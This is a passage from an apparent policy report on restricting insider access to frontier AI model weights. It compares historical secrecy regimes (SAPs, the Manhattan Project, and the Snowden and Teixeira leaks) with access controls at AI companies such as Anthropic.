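Another contractor moved 170 employees to a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) contract. Their clearances were already in the intelligence agencies' shared database, but DIA required new personal histories and judged every case again. After six months it had finished 32 cases. At that rate, the whole group would have taken 32 months.

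The Department of Defense has since addressed some of these problems. Its components may no longer add their own requirements to a nomination without an exception from a senior official. People with access to one SAP can often join another of the same type and sensitivity without starting over, though the most restricted programs do not allow this. A program can also get permission to hold discussions in a private office or conference room in an existing SCIF instead of a separate SAP facility, though it generally can't print or store its documents there.

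The problem of excluding useful people is harder to fix, because SAPs are designed to exclude people. In the most restricted programs, the Department of Defense tells approvers not to consider whether a candidate could help separate programs collaborate. The person most likely to notice that two programs are solving the same problem may therefore never get access to both. The lapsed report to Congress on new programs would have helped, since it had to list similar work. The department still makes its own oversight officials responsible for preventing duplication.

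An agency head can also restrict overseers' access to a SAP, limiting it at the Information Security Oversight Office to the director and one other employee, or in extreme cases to the director alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (1989) described the military advantage of keeping a technology secret as generally accepted, but it also considered how effective oversight of these programs had been. Within two years, a very expensive Navy program became an example of poor oversight.

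### Did secrecy hide the A-12's failure?

The Navy developed the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers, as a SAP. In 1988, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it under a fixed-price contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney defended the program before Congress in April 1990. Within weeks, the contractors told the Navy that they were behind schedule, would exceed the ceiling and could not absorb the loss. Cheney ended the program in January 1991, before any A-12 had flown.

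Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer who investigated the program in 1990, found that analysts with access had already projected costs above the ceiling, but managers preferred more optimistic figures. He blamed a culture that discouraged bad news, and did not think it was unique to the Navy. His findings are some evidence against the argument, made by critics of SAPs, that a short access list hid the program's problems by keeping out independent cost analysts and other skeptics.

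The people who needed to see the problem were therefore on the list, and at least some of them saw it. Secrecy probably still made it easier to stay optimistic, because an official who doubted the managers' figures had fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

The contractors complained instead that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth from earlier secret aircraft programs. If so, compartments helped cause the failure as well as hide it. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the courts could not resolve that part of the dispute because the evidence involved military secrets.

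Defenders of SAPs can point to the F-117, a stealth aircraft that Lockheed developed in secret. It entered service in 1983, five years before the government acknowledged it. They can also point to non-secret programs that failed, such as the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which the Pentagon cancelled in 1985 after spending about $1.8 billion. Agreeing to a fixed price for an aircraft that nobody yet knew how to build would have been risky under any security rules.

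The A-12 therefore supports the claim that secrecy can delay the discovery of a failure, but it is weak evidence that secrecy causes failure. AI companies can avoid much of this risk because they can keep a short list of people who may copy a model's weights without restricting who sees its safety tests, costs or schedule. The A-12's skeptics needed information about the program, not access to the aircraft.

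### A roster for one frontier model

A SAP roster mainly records who is in the program. A roster for weights also has to record what each person may do with them. With invented names, part of one might look like this:

| Name | Task | Kind of access | Approver | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | Install the model in a new data center | Copy the file once, to one named site | Security chief and a senior executive | January 15, 2027 |
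| Nair | Study how the model handles deception | Run code beside the weights, with an output limit | Head of weight security | March 31, 2027 |
| Lindqvist | Train the model further on medical questions | Change the weights through approved functions | Head of weight security | February 12, 2027 |
| Marsh | Replace encryption keys | Administer the machines, with a second administrator | Security chief | January 8, 2027 |
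| Kowalski | Replace failed drives | Touch the hardware, with an escort | Data-center security manager | January 6, 2027 |
| Backup program (owner: Marsh) | Make a weekly backup | Copy the file to one named vault | Security chief and a senior executive | January 31, 2027 |

Each task is specific enough that someone can tell when it is finished. An entry with a vague task like "research" or "infrastructure" would probably get renewed forever. No approver manages the person making the request, so approvers have less reason to say yes just to meet a deadline.

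The last row has no counterpart in a SAP, where the access list includes only people. Software can copy weights without anyone at the keyboard, so the roster has to include software accounts and give each one a human owner. If Marsh leaves, the backup program needs a new owner before it can run again.

The expiry dates fix the weakness in the chemist's case, where access continued until somebody ended it. Nair's access stops on March 31 unless somebody extends it. The servers have to enforce that date automatically, because recording it in a spreadsheet doesn't close the account.

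The company should also keep the roster secret, since it would show a foreign intelligence service whom to recruit. Every night, the security team can compare the roster with the server permissions and shut off any account that is not listed.

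## Compartments in the Manhattan Project and what they cost research

The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented case of a government imposing compartments on frontier science. The Army took over the work in 1942 and spread it across the country. A laboratory in Chicago studied reactors, Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs.

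### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, called compartments "the very heart of security" and said each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes him explaining after the war that he thought the rule kept the work reasonably secure and made people more efficient by forcing them to "stick to their knitting". He did not want scientists using the project to satisfy their curiosity, because it existed to produce a weapon.

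Civilian research committees had required compartments since June 1940, mainly for research groups. The Army extended them to nearly everything. Its rules required managers to put employees in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Engineers divided blueprints so that nobody could tell from one set what a plant was for, and plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one of the Oak Ridge plants, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

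The rule also covered members of Congress. Nobody got access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position", and today's SCI manual uses almost the same wording. Congressional leaders first heard about the project in 1944, when it needed at least $600 million for the coming year.

Sites could exchange information only under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves negotiated one with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. It named the people who could exchange information and allowed them to share only what would benefit the work at both places. It barred exchanges about production reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might be too strict, and within weeks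 Oppenheimer was unhappy with them too.

The historian Goldberg writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical components. Groves's claim about efficiency is most plausible for the factories. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the project's daily operations, later described a production race at Oak Ridge between physicists and young women with no scientific training. He said the women won because the physicists kept stopping to investigate every flicker of the dials.

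### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, told a congressional committee after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier without compartments. A uranium bomb needs the light isotope U-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Szilard testified that scientists had not realized they could produce enough of it because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

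If he was right, Groves was probably not to blame, because British and American committees had both concluded by the end of 1941 that a U-235 bomb was feasible, and Groves took command in September 1942. Any compartments that delayed this conclusion belonged to the civilian committees. Secrecy certainly did some harm in that period. In August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant, visiting from Britain, found that the chairman of the American uranium committee had put the British reports on the bomb in his safe without showing them to the other members. That delay lasted months, which is less than the year and a half in question.

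Szilard also had personal reasons to resent the system. *Leo Szilard*, published by OSTI, a US Energy Department office, quotes a wartime argument for continuing to suspect him until it was certain that he was "100% reliable". On another occasion, Szilard said that compartments had not been very successful because significant matters gradually leaked through them. Such leaks would also have reduced how much the compartments delayed the work.

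Other scientists made more modest versions of Szilard's complaint. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". Compton suggested in December 1942 that more responsible people should be exempt. James Franck, another physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting, but he still thought its secrecy had wasted talent and "precious time". Franck is a more persuasive witness than Szilard because he accepted the Army's main argument. But he gave no figure for the delay, so the claim that it lasted eighteen months depends on Szilard's word.

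### Open discussion inside the fence

As a compromise, Groves let the leading scientists at Los Alamos talk freely with one another as long as the discussion stayed inside the closed site. Oppenheimer insisted that weekly colloquia and other exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems, according to the Nuclear Museum. Elsewhere, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

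Events in 1944 supported Oppenheimer's argument. Los Alamos had planned a gun-type plutonium bomb, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another. Emilio Segrè's group then found that plutonium from the reactors released too many stray neutrons, which would start the chain reaction too early and ruin the explosion. The laboratory had to switch to implosion, which uses shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Segrè's measurement changed the work of theorists, metallurgists, explosives experts and machinists, and nobody could have listed in advance everyone who would need to know the result.

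The scientists accepted isolation in return for open discussion. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and censors read their mail. Richard Feynman, who arrived at Los Alamos as a young theoretical physicist, spent much of his time there testing these barriers. Feynman recounts in *Los Alamos From Below* that workmen had cut a hole in the fence to avoid walking around to the gate. He repeatedly went out through the gate and back in through the hole, until the sergeant noticed that he kept leaving without coming back through the gate.

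The documents were not much safer. At first the laboratory kept them in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and Feynman could pull papers out through a gap underneath. Better locks did not solve the problem. Just after the war he needed a report from the library, which had a vault and armed guards. He couldn't open the vault, but a colleague who was tired of walking there had put copies of every document in nine filing cabinets in his own office. Feynman guessed that the combination was based on the constant e, 2.71828, and the same combination opened all nine. A company that locks up its model weights also has to look for copies that honest employees make to save time.

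### The computing group

Predicting how much energy a bomb would release took more arithmetic than people at Los Alamos could do on desk calculators, so the laboratory used IBM punched-card business machines that could add, multiply and sort. The Army sent young soldiers with engineering ability to run the machines but did not tell them what the numbers meant.

The soldiers finished three problems in nine months. Feynman then took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission from security for Feynman to tell the soldiers what the calculations were for. According to Feynman, they began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. They finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

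One of their methods shows how understanding the work helped. Each problem was a deck of about 50 cards that went through the machines repeatedly. A wrong number on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, and their neighbors in the cycle after that. Previously the group had gone back and repeated the work after an error. Now the soldiers took about ten cards from around the error and ran them separately. The smaller deck cycled faster, so they could correct the affected cards while the main deck kept running. Someone who knew only which holes to punch would have had trouble seeing that this was possible.

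Knowing the purpose probably doesn't explain the whole ninefold gain. Feynman's predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had stopped supervising the group because he was busy making a machine print tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. Groves wanted to prevent this kind of curiosity. Any attentive supervisor would have sped up the work, and the group also started running two or three problems at once on cards of different colors.

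The figures in the story are also slightly inconsistent. Nine problems in three months is three a month, but a colleague in Feynman's account puts the group's output at nearly two a month, which would make the gain about sixfold. Feynman was a practiced storyteller, and he published the account in 1976, some thirty years after the events. His description of the soldiers' methods is detailed enough to make their new initiative believable, but his figures are not a reliable basis for estimating how much secrecy hinders research in general.

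### Uranium solution at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge was to produce enriched uranium, which contains much more U-235 than natural uranium. Its staff were having trouble measuring the U-235 in their samples, and Segrè wanted to go there to help. The Army objected at first because it wanted to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos. When he went, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way, and they said yes.

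The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting U-235, so a chain reaction in solution could start with a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb. The most likely result would have been a lethal burst of radiation rather than a nuclear explosion.

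Oppenheimer had two groups at Los Alamos calculate safe amounts of uranium and sent Feynman to explain them. Feynman found that the danger was greater than Segrè had realized, because workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the two stacks could act as one. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would accept no responsibility for the plant unless they were told the physics. The colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plant.

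The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety, but it does not confirm the details. The hazard was real, since in 1958 enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to high doses of radiation.

Need-to-know depends on officials who can tell what information a job requires. The Army officers at Oak Ridge did not understand how neutrons behave in water, so they could not see that the workers needed this knowledge. The physicists who did understand it had no reason to visit the plant until Segrè went there on other business. Szilard had similarly complained that nobody knew both halves of the problem.

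### What the spies knew and what they passed on

The project's investigators found about a hundred cases of espionage but uncovered no wartime spying by Germany or Japan. The serious losses were to the Soviet Union, then an ally. In early 1943 counterintelligence agents learned that employees at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet consulate through members of the Communist Party. Another leak followed there within about a year. By April 1944 a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information from employees of the Chicago laboratory. One of those employees lost his job and joined an Army post in northern Canada, where security officers found highly classified papers in his luggage.

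Investigators caught these spies during the war, but they did not learn about the espionage at Los Alamos until after the war ended. The National Counterintelligence Center considers the Los Alamos espionage the most useful to the Soviets. Three of the spies there had very different jobs.

| Spy | Job at Los Alamos | What the job required him to know | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist with the British team | How implosion works and the design of the plutonium bomb | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb, with dimensions |
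| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist on implosion tests | How implosion works and what the tests showed | A report on the laboratory and its scientists, then information on implosion |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | The shapes of the parts he made | Sketches of molds for the explosives, then a rough sketch of the whole bomb |

Fuchs was the most damaging of the three, and a stricter need-to-know rule would have done little to stop him, because he needed to understand the bomb's design to help calculate how it would behave. Before moving to Los Alamos, he had worked in New York on a method of separating uranium, and he gave the Soviets information about that too. The Army had kept the two subjects at separate sites, but Fuchs worked at both. Britain had cleared him, and the Americans had accepted that clearance. Feynman, who lived in the same dormitory and borrowed his car, did not suspect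 him.

Hall came to Los Alamos at 18 and approached Soviet intelligence within a year. He learned how implosion worked from his work on the tests, so compartments inside the laboratory could not have hidden it from him. He also knew about work outside his own group because he could attend the scientists' meetings, and stricter rules would have kept some of this from him.

Greenglass, an Army machinist, had the least access. The Army had not told him what Los Alamos was building. He testified in 1951 that he learned it from his wife, who had heard it from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a member of a Soviet spy ring. His first sketches showed parts he had to know about to make them. He assembled his drawing of the whole bomb partly from what he overheard, and physicists who examined it years later found it crude. The drawing is the clearest example of something the Soviets got because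 people at Los Alamos talked too freely, but Fuchs had already given them a much better description.

A spy service can use even an inferior report to check whether its best source is telling the truth. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, and the historian David Holloway has estimated that espionage saved it one or two years. Szilard blamed compartments for a delay of about the same length, but both figures are guesses about what would otherwise have happened.

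### Secret patents

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) tests the harms of secrecy more systematically, using wartime patents. From July 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep an invention secret, and it withheld their patents while the order was in force. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and on November 30, 1945, it canceled most of those still in force. Gross used the cancellation to study how secrecy affected later inventions. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979.

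He could not simply compare secret patents with all the others, because officials tended to choose important inventions, which later patents would cite more often anyway. Instead he used the length of the secrecy. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 might stay secret for only a few months. Suppose S is the share of secret patents from a given year that later patents cited, and N is the same share for similar patents that were never secret. The benefit of shorter secrecy is then roughly

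(S₁₉₄₅ − N₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − N₁₉₄₀).

Each bracket compares patents filed in the same year and technical field. Subtracting the second bracket from the first removes the advantage secret patents have because they are more important, as long as officials did not become much more or less selective during the war. Gross found little sign that they did.

Gross found no effect across all the patents, but among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern. Secrecy did not affect how often firms cited their own patents, which makes sense because a firm can still build on its own secrets. The gap appeared mainly in patents filed three to four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on inventions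 without permanently preventing them.

Firms with government research contracts showed no detectable effect. They could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and this may have protected them. That explanation would fit Los Alamos, where scientists kept the bomb secret from outsiders but could still build on one another's work. But these firms also had the government as a customer, so permission to share may not fully explain the result.

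The orders did keep information from the public. New technical words from the titles of secret patents suddenly became more common in books and other patents in 1945, when the secrecy ended.

The study is a limited guide to compartments. Patents did not list the earlier work they cited until February 1947, so Gross could not count citations in patents issued before then. Patent examiners probably added most of the citations, so they show how similar two inventions are but not whether one inventor learned from another. A secrecy order also stopped a firm from getting its patent and could stop it from selling the invention, so some of the effect may have come from lost profits. Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's own patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945. His results therefore concern secrecy between companies and offer little evidence about compartments between teams in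 the same laboratory.

### A fence around the site or walls inside it

Open discussion inside a closed site was probably the better choice for the scientists designing the bomb. Separating their groups might have kept Greenglass from drawing the whole bomb and Hall from learning about other groups' work. But Fuchs would still have learned about implosion, and changing the bomb's design in 1944 would have been harder. Separating the sites made more sense, because most factory workers could do their jobs without knowing how a bomb worked. Even then, somebody who understood the whole process had to check what each site needed to know for safety.

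Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, made a similar choice after the war. According to siginthistorian (2022), a blog, it replaced many of the compartments at Bletchley Park, its wartime codebreaking center, with careful vetting and freer sharing among its staff. It still gave extra protection to especially sensitive material, and staff could not demand to read another office's reports. Spies got through under both arrangements. John Cairncross passed decoded German messages from Bletchley Park to the Soviets, and Geoffrey Prime spied for them at GCHQ in the 1970s.

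The fence at Los Alamos could protect secrets only if the people inside it were trustworthy, and this was the site's weakest point. Groves put speed ahead of caution when he thought someone was indispensable. In July 1943 he ordered officials to clear Oppenheimer despite his past Communist associations, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Oppenheimer did not turn out to be a spy, but the same pressure to hire scarce experts makes it harder to turn away someone who is.

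Los Alamos had to take this risk because its main secret was knowledge, and the people who needed that knowledge to do their jobs could also give it away. An AI company can avoid the risk for its weights because researchers can discuss them without being able to copy them. The company faces the same choice as Groves for algorithmic insights, since a researcher who knows a technique well enough to improve it can also explain it to a competitor.

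## The Snowden and Teixeira leaks

In its 2004 report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, the 9/11 Commission concluded that the biggest obstacle to combining evidence from every source was American agencies' resistance to sharing it. In January 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Another agency could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, agencies distributed evidence only through compartmented channels or refused requests for it.

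The commission blamed need-to-know because the rule requires officials to predict who will need a piece of information. An analyst who has never heard of a report cannot ask for it. Officials also had little reason to share information, since they could face prosecution for sharing a secret improperly but no penalty for withholding one.

The commission wanted agencies to separate the facts in each report from the sources and methods behind them, and to let as many people as possible search those facts across agencies. Anyone who needed more detail would send a query. Set rules would determine whether it was granted, and the network would keep a record of who had asked. The aim was to control access to particular data rather than to a whole network.

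Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act the same year. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required steps to make information about terrorism easier to share. Agencies seem to have made more progress on wider sharing than on controlling access to particular data. Eight years later, a contractor copied documents in bulk from two top-secret networks.

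### What Snowden could reach

Edward Snowden did not need most of what he took to do his job, unlike Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging spy at Los Alamos, whose work required much of what he gave the Soviets. Snowden was a system administrator for Dell, an NSA contractor, at the agency's center in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes his methods in detail, although the public version has many redactions. Snowden began downloading in bulk on July 12, 2012, and flew to Hong Kong in May 2013. The first news stories based on his documents appeared in June.

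Part of Snowden's work was to move large numbers of files between internal servers. Administrators on the NSA's classified networks could use two ordinary programs, wget and DownThemAll, to fetch many files over slow connections. Snowden gave these programs lists of internal web addresses. If a site numbered its pages, he wrote a short script that collected every page in order. The committee concluded that none of his methods required advanced computer skills.

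Snowden's administrator privileges let him search other employees' personal network drives and copy what he found there. When his own account could not open something, he asked colleagues for their login credentials, and several unwittingly helped him. One of them later lost his clearance and resigned.

A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most people's and asked him about it, and Snowden gave an explanation that fit his job. The NSA's alarms for unusual network traffic did not go off because he regularly moved large amounts of data for legitimate reasons.

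Snowden still had to get the files out of the building. In August 2012 he asked for a desktop computer that served mainly as a screen for a virtual computer running on a server. Many people in Hawaii had the same setup, so he needed no special approval. The setup had a security gap that the NSA apparently did not know about, and he used that gap to move files onto removable media.

In March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and gained access to more documents. His new office did not have the same kind of computer as his old one, so he drove 20 minutes back to the old office after hours. Nothing in his new job required him to visit that building. If the NSA had ended his access to the old office when he changed jobs, he would at least have had to find another way to remove the files.

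Snowden's clearance was valid, but the checks behind it were weak. The NSA approved him in 2009 without learning of an entry about him in Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, because it had checked the database about three weeks too early. In 2010 the CIA, where he had once worked, refused him access because of that entry. In 2011 investigators reviewed his background again without speaking to his CIA supervisors, and the only character references they consulted were his mother and his girlfriend. Better vetting might have kept him out, though the committee could not tell whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had known about the entry.

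### How many documents he took

The House Intelligence Committee reported that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, a top-secret network that many agencies share. That total excludes 374,000 blank documents from an Army message system. Elsewhere in its report the committee gives the total as "nearly" 1.5 million, and its press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), calls the figure an estimate.

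Snowden disputes figures of this size. He told the journalist James Bamford in 2014 that officials had counted every file he touched and that he had taken far fewer. By August 2016, news outlets had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 documents, less than a tenth of one percent of the committee's total. Nobody has publicly established how many of the rest reached anyone else. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small subset. The committee's figure is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of what others could have received from him.

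The committee also wrote that Snowden was not a whistleblower and pointed out that he started downloading two weeks after a reprimand at work. The Intercept's *Newly declassified House intel report on Snowden is rifled with obvious falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions. Committee staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. This weakens the committee's judgments about his motives more than its account of his methods, because it could use the NSA's forensic reconstruction for the latter.

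### What the NSA changed

In June 2013 the NSA began a program called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 security measures. That August, NSA director Keith Alexander announced that the agency would eliminate about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the measures at four sites.

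| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different powers | Done |
| Count administrators and remove powers they did not need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Require a second proof of identity when administrators log in | Partly done, but not for all high-risk users |
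| Monitor privileged users with software | Not fully done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not done |

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had reduced its number of administrators. In 2013, the agency took privileges away from some users and made them justify getting them back. But it could not show the auditors a reduction, because its original count of privileged users was in a spreadsheet it no longer had. Once people started to re-enroll, the number of privileged users rose steadily.

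The NSA's list of people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the agency made everyone reapply. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the old total, called that a reduction and marked the task complete. The number of approved people grew for the next 12 months.

NSA officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that they were proud of their improvements. Their urgency is understandable, but an agency cannot tell whether it has reduced the number of people who have a privilege unless it knows who they are. An AI company would have the same problem if it tried to cut access to its model weights before finding every account that can reach them.

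The two-person rule for data centers would probably not have stopped Snowden, who worked from an ordinary desk. The House committee identified simpler changes that could have stopped him or greatly reduced the amount of data he took: detecting the misuse of bulk-download programs, disabling removable media on computers whose users did not need it, and requiring two people for every transfer to removable media. Two-person control therefore has to cover the action that lets data leave, even when nobody enters a server room.

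### Teixeira and the unheeded warnings

Jack Teixeira needed even less skill than Snowden. He joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and worked at the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, in *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, describes his main duty as maintaining and troubleshooting other people's classified workstations. That work required a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI, which he received in 2021.

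By January 2022 Teixeira was sharing classified information on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. At first he typed it out, and later he posted images of hundreds of documents. The documents covered subjects such as the war in Ukraine, and nearly all had visible classification markings. He continued until shortly before his arrest in April 2023.

Teixeira found much of the material by searching a classified network from a secure workstation. A government audit that prosecutors gave the court in *United States v. Teixeira* showed hundreds of searches. According to Good Morning America, his search terms included "Uvalde" and "Buffalo tops shooting", which refer to two mass shootings in 2022. As a workstation technician, he had no plausible work reason to search for either.

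Teixeira's superiors noticed some of this behavior. Air Force memoranda from September 2022, October 2022 and February 2023 record cautions not to take notes on classified information, not to "deep dive" into it and not to view material unrelated to his main duty. The U.S. Attorney's Office counts two warnings. He kept his access throughout and was arrested about seven months after the first memorandum.

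The Air Force inspector general found that some people in Teixeira's unit had deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. Fuller reporting to those officials could have shortened the leak by several months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The inspector general also found that people on the night shift sometimes worked alone for hours and that nobody controlled what they printed.

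The unit had also made need-to-know less clear. Leaders encouraged technical staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The idea had some merit, since Feynman's computing group at Los Alamos had worked faster after learning the purpose of its calculations. But the inspector general concluded that the briefings contained more sensitive information than the staff needed to understand the mission. The briefings also made it harder for colleagues to question why a technician was looking at intelligence.

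The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The wing's commander lost his post, and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of keeping and transmitting national defense information, and in November a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The judge called it "truly unfortunate" that others had not tried harder to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*. A court-martial in 2025 added a dishonorable discharge but no more prison time, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice* (2025).

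### A written rule and an open network

Snowden and Teixeira had both been formally approved for classified work and had agreed in writing to follow the rules. The rules limited them to information they needed for their jobs, but the networks generally checked only an account's clearance and compartments. Compliance with that limit otherwise depended on the men's restraint and on their colleagues' willingness to intervene.

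Support staff are a particular problem for a system based on labels. Suppose one analyst works with intercepted communications (SI), another with satellite intelligence (TK) and a third with reports from human sources (HCS). Each analyst needs access to one compartment. The technician who repairs their workstations might see any of this material on a screen, so the office clears him for all three compartments. He now has wider access than any of the analysts, although his job does not require him to read any of the material.

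Agencies can reduce this problem by deciding clearance and network access separately. A technician may need a clearance because he could glimpse a secret while replacing a monitor. But he does not need an account that can search for secrets, and he can test a repaired workstation with a harmless sample document. This restriction would have blocked Teixeira's searches, though he could still have picked up papers in the office or listened at briefings.

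Snowden's position is harder to restrict. An administrator who moves and backs up files can usually read them too, unless the files are encrypted and another person controls the keys. That person then becomes a target. Administrators can also change permissions, so a second person has to approve those changes and any bulk copying.

A daily limit on copying documents would have affected the two leaks very differently. By the committee's estimate, Snowden removed an average of almost 4,900 documents a day between July 12, 2012, and mid-May 2013. Under an illustrative limit of 200 a day, he could have taken about 61,000 in that time, or 4% of the total. Teixeira shared hundreds of documents over more than a year, an average of a few a day at most, so the same limit would not have stopped him.

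Automatic checks on searches would have been more useful in Teixeira's case. The network evidently recorded his searches, since the government could count them later. But his supervisors already knew enough to warn him in writing, so another alert might only have led to another written warning. The unit needed a rule that suspended his access after a warning until someone outside his chain of command had reviewed it.

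### Would tighter limits have blocked useful sharing?

Defenders of wider sharing can reply that stricter controls would bring back the conditions the 9/11 Commission criticized. If an agency restricts every report to a named team, an analyst elsewhere may never find the detail that connects two cases. NSA officials told the Pentagon's auditors that the move from "need to know" toward "need to share" had changed how most of their computer systems had to work, and that they had to balance security against the demands of the mission.

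This is a good argument against restricting every document to a team, but a much weaker one against the measures that would have stopped Snowden. Analysts can still search and read if removable media is disabled on most computers or transfers require a second person. Someone looking for al Hazmi in 2000 needed to find a report but did not need to remove documents in bulk.

Teixeira's case comes closer to conflicting with the commission's aims, because stopping him early would have meant restricting what he could read. But the commission was trying to help people who investigate threats, and few investigations would suffer if a computer technician could not search for intelligence. Applying the same restriction to analysts would do real harm, because their best discoveries sometimes come from searches outside their assignments. Even an alarm for unusual searches could discourage analysts if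 every alarm led to an unpleasant interview.

The commission's own proposal allows for this distinction. An agency could let analysts search widely but limit support staff to what a task requires, and it could strictly control copying for everyone. An administrator repairing a failed server at night would still have to wake a colleague before copying its data, and the delay could interrupt work that depends on the network. The agency would have to pay for a second person on every shift or accept slower repairs.

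### The matching jobs at an AI company

Snowden's closest counterpart at an AI company is a system administrator who also copies model files between data centers. That job combines two of the six kinds of access to weights, administering the machines and copying the file. An alarm based only on transfer size would miss a thief with this job, because moving terabytes is part of the work. The company has to check each transfer against the task and destination on its access list, even when the size looks normal.

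At an AI company, Teixeira's counterpart is a technician who repairs hardware in the data center or at researchers' desks. The technician may have to touch a machine that holds the weights but does not need an account that can read them. The company can escort the technician and track every drive that the technician removes. Repairs at a researcher's desk deserve the same care, because someone who installs hidden software on the researcher's computer can use the researcher's access.

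A small leak of weights would matter less than a small leak of intelligence. Teixeira did serious damage with a few hundred documents, each readable on its own. At one megabyte each, 300 images would total 300 megabytes, which is about 0.02% of the size of Kimi K3's weights and far too little to run the model. Limits on how much data can leave a system are therefore more useful for protecting weights than they would have been against Teixeira. But they would do little to protect a company's algorithmic insights, since a technician could photograph a description of one on a researcher's screen.

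## Who can reach model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the dangers of its models and how it guards their weights. The first in the current series, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and lists ten security controls. An April report on a model called Mythos Preview repeats the list. The company's August report lists the same ten, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog.

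The controls are part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is meant to protect weights against most attackers without state backing, such as criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. In February it covered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not the less capable Haiku 4.5. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's third security level, SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 will stop the insiders who pose the greatest risk.

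Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy listed the controls the standard required. Anthropic dropped those lists because it found them too rigid. The ten controls are therefore the company's current practice, and it could presumably replace one without breaking its policy.

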